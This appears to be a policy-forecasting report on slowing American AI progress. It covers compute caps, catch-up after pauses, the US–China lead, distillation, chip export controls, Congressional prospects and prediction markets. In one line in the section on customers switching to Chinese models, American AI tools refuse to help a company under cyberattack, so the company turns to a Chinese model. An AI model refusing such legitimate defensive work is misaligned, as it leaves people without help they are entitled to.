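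A restriction to inference-only chips would take effect slowly unless governments also retired the existing chips. At the rate of wear assumed in GATE, about half of the existing chips would still work after two years, and better algorithms would more than make up for the lost chips. The restriction could sustain a long pause but would do little to delay a milestone in 2027 or 2028.

### Catching up when a limit ends

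Companies may make up for lost time once a limit ends, because they would still have all their chips and could return them to research at once. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to a proposed agreement between the United States and China to pause software progress from about 2030 while companies keep building data centres. Total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033. The essay uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast, taking about two weeks instead of a year.

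The same estimate suggests that even a short halt would delay the end of an explosion by much less than the length of the halt. Suppose an explosion would take 12 months at today's level of compute, but a one-year halt comes first, during which total compute grows fourfold. The explosion would then be 2.6 times as fast and take about four and a half months. It would end roughly 16.5 months from now instead of 12, a delay of less than five months. The faster explosion would also leave less time to study the most dangerous systems as they appeared.

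*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* rejects pauses because they don't give people the most time at the stage when they need it. The essay prefers limits on research compute that regulators can adjust, combined with a tax on model deployment based on the models' capabilities.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives reasons to doubt that companies would catch up completely after a halt. Impressive new systems attract researchers, which speeds up later progress. Without these systems, the effort needed to catch up might never materialise. If customers and investors expected no better models for a year, they would probably pay for fewer data centres too, and compute would not grow fourfold during the halt.

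However, a cap that moves chips to paying customers weakens this reply. The more a company earns during a slowdown, the more chips it can buy for when the limit ends. A policy that reduces the commercial cost may therefore also let companies catch up faster. The AI Futures Project considers this a smaller problem for a limit in one country than for an international agreement, because a domestic limit would probably last no more than about a year. But by its own estimate of the effect of more compute, one year of growth is enough to matter. Regulators could reduce the problem by raising the research share in small steps instead of removing the cap all at once.

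### Telling safety work from capability work

Much research makes models both safer and more capable. Under the AI Futures Project's compute minimums, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research. At p = 0.5, cutting the research share from 64% to 5% would make 12 months of progress take about 43 months. Counting the capability gains from safety research raises the effective share to 10% and reduces that time to about 30 months.

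The August proposal deals with this by making companies publish nearly all the results and code from their safety research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5%, so that little would be lost if companies misused all of it. However, the publication requirement might lead researchers to avoid experiments on the company's best models for fear of revealing how those models work. Dean and Larsen instead count any work that advances capabilities towards the cap, even if it also makes models safer. Their rule would be harder to abuse, but useful safety experiments would have to compete with capability research for the same few chips.

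Companies would also have an incentive to misreport. Dean and Larsen think that basic logging is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to deceive the auditor. If this means 6% of total compute, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21%. At p = 0.5, it would then make 12 months of progress in 21 months instead of 25, so the cap would still slow it considerably.

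### Who could impose a limit

No law now gives an American agency clear authority over how companies divide their compute. The AI Futures Project believes the government could require a slowdown with little preparation, but accepts that some measures, such as creating an agency with the power to compel audits, may need approval from Congress. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* expects the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections to bring more scrutiny of AI companies. President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, so a law could still take a long time.

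If the companies agreed on a cap among themselves, existing exemptions for joint research would only partly protect them from competition law, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. If one company adopted a cap alone, it could publish audited disclosures, which might persuade some rivals to follow.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to define now the point at which automated AI research becomes severely dangerous, but to move resources away from the riskiest work only after companies reach that point. They are not sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harm, especially if the government regulates badly.

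If the recent forecasts for 2027 are right, waiting to impose a cap would shorten the delay it produces. Suppose an intelligence explosion would otherwise begin at the end of that year and a 15% cap halves the rate of progress. Starting the cap in July instead of January would reduce the delay from 12 months to six. The objection that China would use the time to overtake the United States applies in both cases.

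## What slowing down in the United States does to its lead over China

A common objection to slowing AI down in the United States is that Chinese developers would carry on, take the lead and win the customers. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, accepts part of this. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if American companies slow down by more than their lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

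Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind American ones and keep improving at their present pace. They would catch up in seven months if American progress stopped, and in 14 if it continued at half speed. The objection rests on this arithmetic, which assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. ChinaTalk disputed that assumption in December 2026. It put Chinese models six to seven months behind and estimated that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American companies so closely.

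### How followers gain from leaders

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to escape the wind. The best-known way of doing this is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now use more than half of their computing for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A rival that trains on the resulting models' answers gets some of the benefit without repeating the trial and error. In one study, a small DeepSeek model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. Because both models were DeepSeek's, the result shows that distillation works, but not how much anyone has gained from American models.

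The copying is extensive. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges in three months to Alibaba alone. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a capability, others can distil it from that developer's models, so a safeguard works only if it stops nearly everyone from copying.

Followers also save money by waiting. ChinaTalk points out that specialised datasets and practice environments for reinforcement learning often become more widely available, at far lower prices, months after the leading companies first buy them. Methods spread through publications, job changes and gossip. For example, Epoch AI notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months despite limited public information. Spies can also steal secrets or the model itself.

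Researchers disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning, which a developer has to do for itself. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges, a figure Toner (2026) cited to the Senate. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the likely effect of that activity "very mixed". Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to a new architecture.

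The delays of November 2026 are better evidence. The Business Times cites people familiar with Z.AI and Moonshot who said that safeguards against distillation had slowed both companies. Moonshot has responded by distilling from Google's and Meta's models, which suggests that it can't do as well without distillation. But both companies were also short of chips, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to the safeguards alone.

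### How ChinaTalk derives its figures

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The analysis compares this gap with an estimate of how large it should be from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates, partly from DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

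A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months:

lead without following = 3.25 × log₂(compute advantage).

By this formula, distillation helps Chinese companies as much as two doublings of their chips would, which is four times as many. The 13 months also fit the earlier trends, because effective compute that grows twelvefold a year takes about 13 months to grow sixteenfold. If progress is now twice as fast, however, the same advantage in chips is worth only six or seven months.

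Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, making it about nine months. This adjustment does not fit the other estimates. If the difference in compute alone would put Chinese companies 13 months behind, following American companies saves them only four months. If following saves them 6.5 months, as IFP estimates, they would be over 15 months behind without it. ChinaTalk suspects that following saves them somewhat more than 6.5 months, since IFP counts only distillation.

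### What other estimates of the gap measure

Epoch AI's seven-month figure is an average of gaps that ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also reports that downloadable models lag by four months, or eight points on its Capabilities Index. Gaining eight points at the usual pace of about 15 points a year would take more than six months, so one dataset can support different estimates of the same lag.

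The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that China's leading downloadable models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025 (NDTV). Its tests covered finding security flaws, analysing encryption and carrying out longer cyberattacks without help (Dagens PS, *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*), so the estimate is most useful for judging when attackers could get a given ability. The American standards institute NIST assessed a wider set of abilities in April and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (Inc. Russia).

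Scores without dates are harder to use. Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that the best Chinese model scored 3% below the best American one on the LiveBench test, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. In late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best American one 65, a gap of 28%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The two indexes contain different tests, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its own, so the larger gap does not mean that the American lead grew ninefold in a few weeks.

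All the estimates in months are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long Chinese companies will need to reach today's frontier. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) similarly argue that policy should consider how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. They say forecasting this change requires separating what Chinese companies can do alone from what they get from the United States.

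### Limits on compute

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs, such as compute or the use of AI for research, would significantly reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up half its compute loses much less than half its lead.

The formula gives a rough idea of the size. The last column assumes that following recovers half of whatever lead the extra compute produces.

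| Limit on American companies | Remaining compute advantage | Lead without following | Lead with following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half the research compute | 8-fold | 10 months | 5 months |
| Research share cut from 64% to 15% | 3.75-fold | 6 months | 3 months |

This result assumes that the gain from following shrinks in proportion to the lead. If following instead gave a fixed gain of 6.5 months, the 15% cap would erase the lead. A proportional gain is more plausible, because a company has less to copy as it gets closer to the leader, but nobody has measured how the gain shrinks. The table shows the size at which the lead would eventually settle. The lead would take time to fall that far, so a cap that lasted only a few months would reduce it less.

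### Holding models back for longer

If American companies delayed only the release of new models, they would keep developing at full speed, but Chinese companies would have to wait longer for models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the real lead and possibly widen it.

Suppose an American company finishes a model in month 0 and would normally release it at once. A Chinese company matches it in month 7 if it follows, or in month 13 if it doesn't, so following saves it six months. Suppose instead that the American company holds the model back for six months.

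| Effect on the Chinese company | It matches the model in | Lead between internal models | Lead between public models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hold | Month 7 | 7 months | 7 months |
| Hold costs it all six months | Month 13 | 13 months | 7 months |
| Hold costs it three months | Month 10 | 10 months | 4 months |
| Hold costs it nothing | Month 7 | 7 months | 1 month |

In the second row, customers see the same American lead as before, although everything reaches them six months later, and the internal lead nearly doubles. This is the most favourable case, and the third row is probably closer to the truth. Chinese companies could still learn from older American models during the hold, and some of their gains come from chips, job changes and theft, which a release date does not affect.

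A hold can delay the follower by no more than the time it saves by following. If the American company waited nine months instead of six, the Chinese company would still match the model in month 13, and the public lead would shrink to four months. If the American company waited more than 13 months, the Chinese product would come out first.

Stronger safeguards against distillation also reduce how much a hold would slow Chinese companies. Anthropic estimates that its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Developers who use Claude for programming can also still see the commands it runs, even if its reasoning is hidden, and can train on them. If the safeguards work despite this, Chinese companies would fall 13 months behind even without a hold. A six-month hold would then slow them no further and cut the public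 lead from 13 months to seven.

The lead that matters depends on the danger. The internal lead determines who first has AI that can automate research, and the public lead determines which product customers buy. Attackers can use whatever they can download. Politicians mostly see the public lead, so a hold could convince them that the United States was losing even as its internal lead grew. Qian argues that nobody in Washington has said how large a lead would permit a slowdown, and that policymakers implicitly always want a larger one.

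### Export controls on chips

The lead rests largely on compute, so a security rule on chip supply can widen it before any slowdown begins. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip two generations behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including that shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, that each chip must pass independent testing in the United States, and that importers pay a 25% tariff.

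Few of the H200 chips have arrived. China's planning agency approves each purchase separately, and ByteDance and Tencent have received only about 10,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. Beijing, which wants its companies to buy domestic processors, has therefore limited the supply of H200s at least as much as Washington has.

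Renting matters more because, according to 80,000 Hours, Chinese companies get most of their American computing power from data centres abroad, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore. The US rule of November 2026 covers arrangements above roughly 750 H100 chips. Operators that already provide such services need permission to continue after 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The Business Times reports that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027.

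Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by VOA, expects the safeguards against distillation to delay interim updates first and the limits on renting to delay flagship models later. By the formula above, halving Chinese companies' compute would add about three months to the American lead, or half that if they can still follow. Tom's Hardware gives an estimate of a nine-month gap if both pressures continue, which is close to what IFP's figures imply if Chinese companies lose part of the benefit of following.

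### What Nvidia loses and wants

China once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules could cost Nvidia another $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the rules would not affect total revenue because so many other customers were waiting, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). She is probably right while chips are scarce. Most of the chips that China cannot have will go to American buyers, which widens the compute gap because the United States gets more chips and China gets fewer.

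Nvidia nevertheless lobbied for years to sell more to China, and the administration refused its request to sell the more advanced Blackwell chips there. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that keeping American chips out would help Chinese chipmakers. He has a point, because Huawei gains customers and experience whenever Nvidia is absent. But Nvidia also has a commercial interest in this argument, since it will need Chinese customers once the shortage ends. Since Huang's departure, Nvidia has set up a board committee on national security and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

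### China's own chips

Chinese factories are unlikely to make up China's shortfall in AI computing power during a U.S. slowdown of a year or two. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China and that American chips will provide two-thirds of Chinese AI compute at the end of 2027. China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it makes too little fast memory. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year contain Chinese memory.

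In a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, tells investors in May 2026 that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and received 16,000. Huawei could make about 750,000 that year for all its customers, and he expected the shortage to last around three years. DeepSeek has already failed several times to train a model on Chinese hardware, and Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether that hardware can sustain long training runs.

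Other Chinese advantages would not replace the chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian notes that power is useless to an AI company without processors and memory. Researchers are also not leaving America in large numbers. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

### Which customers would switch

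Customers who care mainly about price have already started switching to Chinese models. AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* reports that by July 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese, and attributes this to price, not capability. A delay to the next American model would matter less to these customers than a price cut.

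American companies have the most to lose in programming. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue. Customers who pay for the best model would have little reason to leave while the public lead stayed at seven months, but many might leave if it fell to one month. Safeguards can also drive customers away even when they don't delay a model's release. The Nightly describes a company under cyberattack that turned to a Chinese model because the American tools refused to help.

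Revenue that American developers lose would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. Many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to run, partly because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves, as Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* explained in 2025. An American customer who switches to a Chinese model may therefore pay an American company to host it. 80,000 Hours puts the combined income of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the Chinese industry may stay unprofitable until 2030. A delay would probably reduce American developers' ability to buy chips more than it would increase their Chinese rivals' ability to do so.

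### What would make the analysis wrong

ChinaTalk's conclusion fails if Chinese companies gain little from following American ones. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models because he thinks copying can help a company catch up but rarely overtake. Interconnected adds that Chinese technology giants can train on data from their own services and need distillation less than start-ups do. If one of these giants overtook the start-ups, American release delays would slow frontier progress in China less.

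The Chinese government could also pool the country's chips. The AI Futures Project, using figures for 2025, assumed that the United States had about five times China's total compute, much less than the sixteenfold advantage between leading companies. If pooling reduced the advantage to fivefold, the formula implies that China would gain about five and a half months, not counting any benefit from following. Stealing an unreleased American model would gain China even more time, and there is more to steal when companies hold models back longer.

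Automated research is the largest uncertainty, because a company whose AI can improve itself can advance without following a leader. If a rule held American progress to its historical rate while a Chinese company three months behind used AI to advance 1.7 times as fast, the Chinese company would catch up in a little over four months.

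## Combining the constraints in one forecast

If a research cap would delay a milestone by a year but has a one-in-five chance of happening, it should move a forecast by much less than a year. The size of the shift depends on what else might happen and on whether a cap is more likely when AI advances quickly.

### Setting up the calculation

A forecaster first has to choose between a milestone's internal and public dates, because a rule can affect the two very differently. The examples below use the internal date of a milestone such as a superhuman AI researcher.

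The baseline must exclude any constraint the forecaster plans to add. The forecaster can therefore use the AI Futures Project's dates, which exclude a deliberate slowdown, but not Metaculus dates.

The scenarios must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. Each scenario gets a delay relative to the baseline, and

mean delay = sum of (probability × delay).

The probabilities in this example are invented.

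| Scenario | Probability | Delay | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No binding limit | 30% | None | 0 |
| Release limits only | 50% | 1 month | 0.5 months |
| Research cap | 20% | 12 months | 2.4 months |
| All scenarios | 100% | | 2.9 months |

The one-month delay comes from lost revenue. It is several times longer than the delay a single 18-day hold would cause, so it assumes repeated restrictions that also make investors cautious. The 12-month figure is Dean and Larsen's rough estimate for a 15% cap.

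The mean delay is 2.9 months, but the median is only one month, because the delay has an 80% chance of being a month or less. The cap accounts for more than four-fifths of the mean. If its probability fell to 10% and release limits became 60% likely, the mean would drop to 1.8 months and the median would stay the same. The mean therefore depends heavily on the cap's probability, which is the hardest number to estimate. The median is enough for a forecaster who must name a single date, but anyone deciding how much safety work could fit in before the milestone needs to know about the one-in-five chance of an extra year.

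The public date would move further if release limits also kept each new model from the public for two months. That scenario's delay would then be three months, raising the mean to 3.9 months and the median to three.

### When fast progress makes a rule more likely

The table gives the cap the same probability however fast AI advances, but companies and governments mostly restrict AI after it has alarmed them, as the pauses after the Hugging Face attack showed.

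In one example, the cap is the only constraint and there are two equally likely worlds, one fast and one slow. Without a cap, the milestone arrives in June 2027 in the fast world and December 2028 in the slow one. The forecaster gives a cap a 35% chance in the fast world, where AI frightens people sooner, and a 5% chance in the slow one, so the overall probability of a cap is still 20%.

The mean delay is 0.35 × 12 = 4.2 months in the fast world and 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 months in the slow one. The expected gap between the two dates therefore shrinks from 18 months to

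18 − 4.2 + 0.6 = 14.4 months.

A forecaster who treated the cap as independent of progress would give it a 20% chance in both worlds. Both dates would then move 2.4 months later and stay 18 months apart. This mistake would leave the overall mean delay at 2.4 months but change the probabilities of particular dates.

| Chance that the milestone arrives | No cap possible | Cap 20% likely in both worlds | Cap 35% likely in the fast world, 5% in the slow |
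|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 50% | 40% | 32.5% |
| By the end of 2028 | 100% | 90% | 97.5% |

Ignoring the dependence makes both very early and very late dates look too likely.

The dependence also makes conditional forecasts easy to misread. If a cap happens, the world is probably the fast one (87.5%), and the milestone arrives on average about 14 months after June 2027, compared with about 11 months if no cap happens. These averages are less than four months apart, even though the cap delays the milestone by 12 months in either world.

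Metaculus once asked forecasters when AI systems would be able to develop AI software, depending on whether the United States restricted compute before 2026. They answered 13 July 2028 with a restriction and 10 April 2027 without one, a difference of 15 months. If they thought fast progress made a restriction more likely, they must have expected the restriction to cause a delay of more than 15 months. Only 12 people took part, and because the United States imposed no such restriction, the 2028 forecast can't be checked.

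One weakness of the two-world example is that delaying a June 2027 milestone by 12 months would require a cap that starts in January and slows progress to a third of its pace. If the cap started in April and only halved the pace, the last three months of work would take six. The milestone would then be delayed by three months, and the mean delay in the fast world would be about one month. The expected gap would be 17.6 months, almost as large as without any rule. Fast progress makes a rule more likely, but it also leaves less time for the rule to delay the milestone.

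### Adding a shortage of money

Investors are more likely to withdraw in the slow world, where models disappoint and revenue falls short of what companies have promised to pay their suppliers. Suppose they withdraw at the start of 2028 and all remaining work then takes 1.5 times as long. The forecaster gives this funding shock a 10% chance in the fast world and a 20% chance in the slow one, whether or not there is a cap.

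| World | Research cap | Milestone with steady funding | Milestone with a funding shock | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | No | June 2027 | June 2027 | None |
| Fast | Yes | June 2028 | September 2028 | 3 months |
| Slow | No | December 2028 | June 2029 | 6 months |
| Slow | Yes | December 2029 | December 2030 | 12 months |

The mean delay rises only from 4.2 to 4.3 months in the fast world, but from 0.6 to 1.9 months in the slow one. The expected gap widens again, from 14.4 to 15.6 months. Rules mostly delay the early dates and a shortage of money mostly delays the late ones, so their effects on the gap partly cancel, although both push the average date back.

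The table also shows how one delay can enlarge another. In the fast world, the milestone arrives too early for the shock to delay it, unless a cap has already postponed the milestone. Simultaneous slowdowns also multiply. If a cap doubles the time research takes and a shortage of money lengthens it by half, 12 months of progress take 12 × 2 × 1.5 = 36 months. The combined delay is 24 months, while the separate delays of 12 and six months add up to 18.

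Delays can also overlap. If a company postpones a training run until January but its chips arrive in February, the postponement adds no delay. When two obstacles hold up the same step at the same time, the total delay is the longer of the two, not their sum. Similarly, a fixed ceiling on research compute has no effect on a company that cannot afford to reach it. Observers might conclude that the ceiling is harmless, then find that it slows the company once investors provide more money.

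A rule can also change the chance of a funding shock. Release limits reduce sales, which makes a shock more likely. A research cap, by contrast, leaves more chips for paying customers and may raise revenue at first. A more careful forecast would therefore estimate the chance of a shock separately for each rule.

### What the new Congress could pass

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. President Trump remains in office and reminded reporters after the election that "I have the power of the veto" (Reuters, *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*). He also told Politico that he did not want to spend two years "vetoing everything" (WHYY,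 *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep*).

A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House would have to join the Democrats.

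Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks an AI bill could probably reach 60 votes because concern about AI crosses party lines. He doubts that a strong one could survive a veto without another shocking event. Wiblin wants a slowdown, so his doubt about surviving a veto deserves more weight than his optimism about reaching 60 votes.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes four main proposals, which would affect a forecast in different ways.

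| Proposal | Main provision | Likely effect on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lets the commerce secretary suspend development, release or internal use that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Little until the secretary uses the power |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Requires developers to be able to shut their systems down and lets the government order it after certain catastrophes | Little until a catastrophe |
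| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Prohibits models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards exist | A halt to the most important research, of unknown length |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pauses advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists | A halt of unknown length |

None of these would cap the share of compute that goes to research. A new outline of the FRONTIER Act comes closest to Dean and Larsen's proposal, because it would require disclosures and audits when AI helps to build new models. Regulators would need such information to enforce a cap, but disclosure alone would probably delay progress very little.

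The FRONTIER Act has been in committee since July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, published a new outline on 19 November, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on. The two must also settle what happens to state laws. The original text would bar states from adding certain obligations for AI developers, while Trahan's version would let stronger state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objects to a three-year ban on state rules because "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). A technology industry representative on the same panel wanted one national standard.

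States can act without the president. Democrats now hold 30 governorships, and Wiblin wants California to impose strong rules until Congress can. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, which could slow the growth of computing power without any law about AI models.

Congress may have more success with provisions it attaches to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a Senate amendment would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to China, though the version the House passed had nothing comparable. Such a ban would mainly slow Chinese developers, so it belongs in a forecast of the American lead and would barely change a forecast of when American developers reach a given capability.

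### Incidents as triggers

Wiblin credits the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon with doing more than anything else to build support in Congress. He guesses that it would take something at least as shocking to change Trump's mind or produce a majority large enough to override him. A forecaster can build this into the estimate:

chance of a cap = (chance of an incident × chance of a cap after one) + (chance of no incident × chance of a cap without one).

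Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of such an incident during 2027 at 25%, and the chance of a cap at 30% if the incident happens and 2% if it doesn't. The overall chance of a cap is then 7.5% + 1.5% = 9%. To reach the 20% in the first example, the same forecaster would have to believe that about three in four such incidents lead to a cap. The 20% therefore looks high for a federal law in 2027. It is easier to defend if it also includes state laws, orders from the administration and caps that companies adopt themselves. With 9% for a cap and 61% for release limits, the mean delay falls from 2.9 months to 1.7.

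More capable agents can do more damage, so incidents are also more likely when progress is fast. This is one reason to assign a cap a much higher probability in the fast world than in the slow one.

The length of the delay may depend on the incident too. Wiblin expects that after a severe enough incident, the public might welcome interference with AI companies, and campaigners would unite behind a simple demand to ban superintelligence. The result could be a halt instead of a carefully designed cap. The administration can also act without Congress, as it did in June.

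### What forecasting questions measure

Several public questions give odds on American AI rules, but they define a rule so differently that their prices can't be compared. All prices below are from before the election.

In July, 820 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 21% chance to the question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. It resolves yes if a law or executive order in 2026 introduces at least one new AI safety requirement for a private company that develops or deploys AI models. In Manifold's version of the same question, the requirement must be intended to prevent material harm from a system's general capabilities or misuse, for example through mandatory risk assessments or incident reporting.

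The prediction market Kalshi put the chance of AI regulation at 32% in March. Its terms, which appear in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, require a bill to become law by 1 January 2027 and do at least one of four things to products that use large language models:

- forbid their creation
- limit how developers train them
- prevent certain uses
- restrict trade in them with foreign countries

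Polymarket, another prediction market, gave a 9% chance in June that an AI safety bill would be "signed into federal law" by 31 December 2026. According to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*, a bill counts only if it prohibits the creation or release of specific AI systems, limits their training, prevents certain uses or requires human oversight. People had traded only about $99,000 on the question.

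A narrower question on Manifold stood at 35% in June, days after the government's action against Anthropic. It resolves yes only if, by the end of 2026, a new law or a final binding rule in the Federal Register specifically regulates models about as dangerous as Claude Mythos 5, or requires testing or licences for them.

The differences become clear when the terms are applied to possible events.

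| Event | Metaculus | Kalshi | Polymarket | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A directive to one company, like June's | Probably not | No | No | No |
| A signed law that requires incident reports | Yes | No | No | Only if it targets the most dangerous models |
| A signed law against AI in one everyday use | Only if meant to prevent material harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| A limit on training, passed over a veto | Yes | Yes | Unclear, because nobody signs it | Only if it targets the most dangerous models |

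The event that most restricted a model in 2026 would not clearly have counted in any of them. A law against customer-service chatbots could count in two, even if it did not slow frontier research. The exact terms also mattered in 2025. Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images made with AI, but Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* notes that the act did not count. That market's price was one cent on the dollar by December.

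These questions expire within weeks, so a forecast for 2027 needs questions with later deadlines. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). That is about 12% a year if the risk is constant. Most safety checks would delay release more than research, so the chance of a research cap should be lower. In Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025), 72 forecasters gave a 10% chance that the government would have this power over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. Both figures are more than a year old and predate the restrictions of 2026 and the Democratic victory.

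Small markets can also be inconsistent. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* gave a 69% chance that such a law would take effect before 2029 but only a 66% chance before 2030, even though any law that takes effect before 2029 also meets the later deadline.

### Published scenarios that join policy and progress

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. It is the plan behind the agreement that Forethought fears could collapse. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction, but calls it "plausible enough to aim for". The ten-year delay therefore depends on governments following the plan, and the project's announcement doesn't include a probability that they will.

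The forecaster has to supply that probability, and even a small one can shift the mean. A 2% chance of a 120-month delay adds 2.4 months to the mean, as much as a 20% chance of a 12-month cap, but it would not change the median. The 2030 baseline may also be too late now, given the same group's November forecasts, and an agreement cannot delay a system that already exists.

The plan tries to slow algorithmic progress but not data-centre construction. One commenter on the announcement thinks it does too little. If researchers remain free to publish, he expects one of them to find a method so efficient that a dangerous AI could run on modest hardware. Another commenter considers this unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. A supporter of the plan suggests the opposite, letting algorithms improve while governments tightly restrict the supply of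 compute. He thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years. These guesses differ so much partly because nobody knows how far research can continue without more chips.

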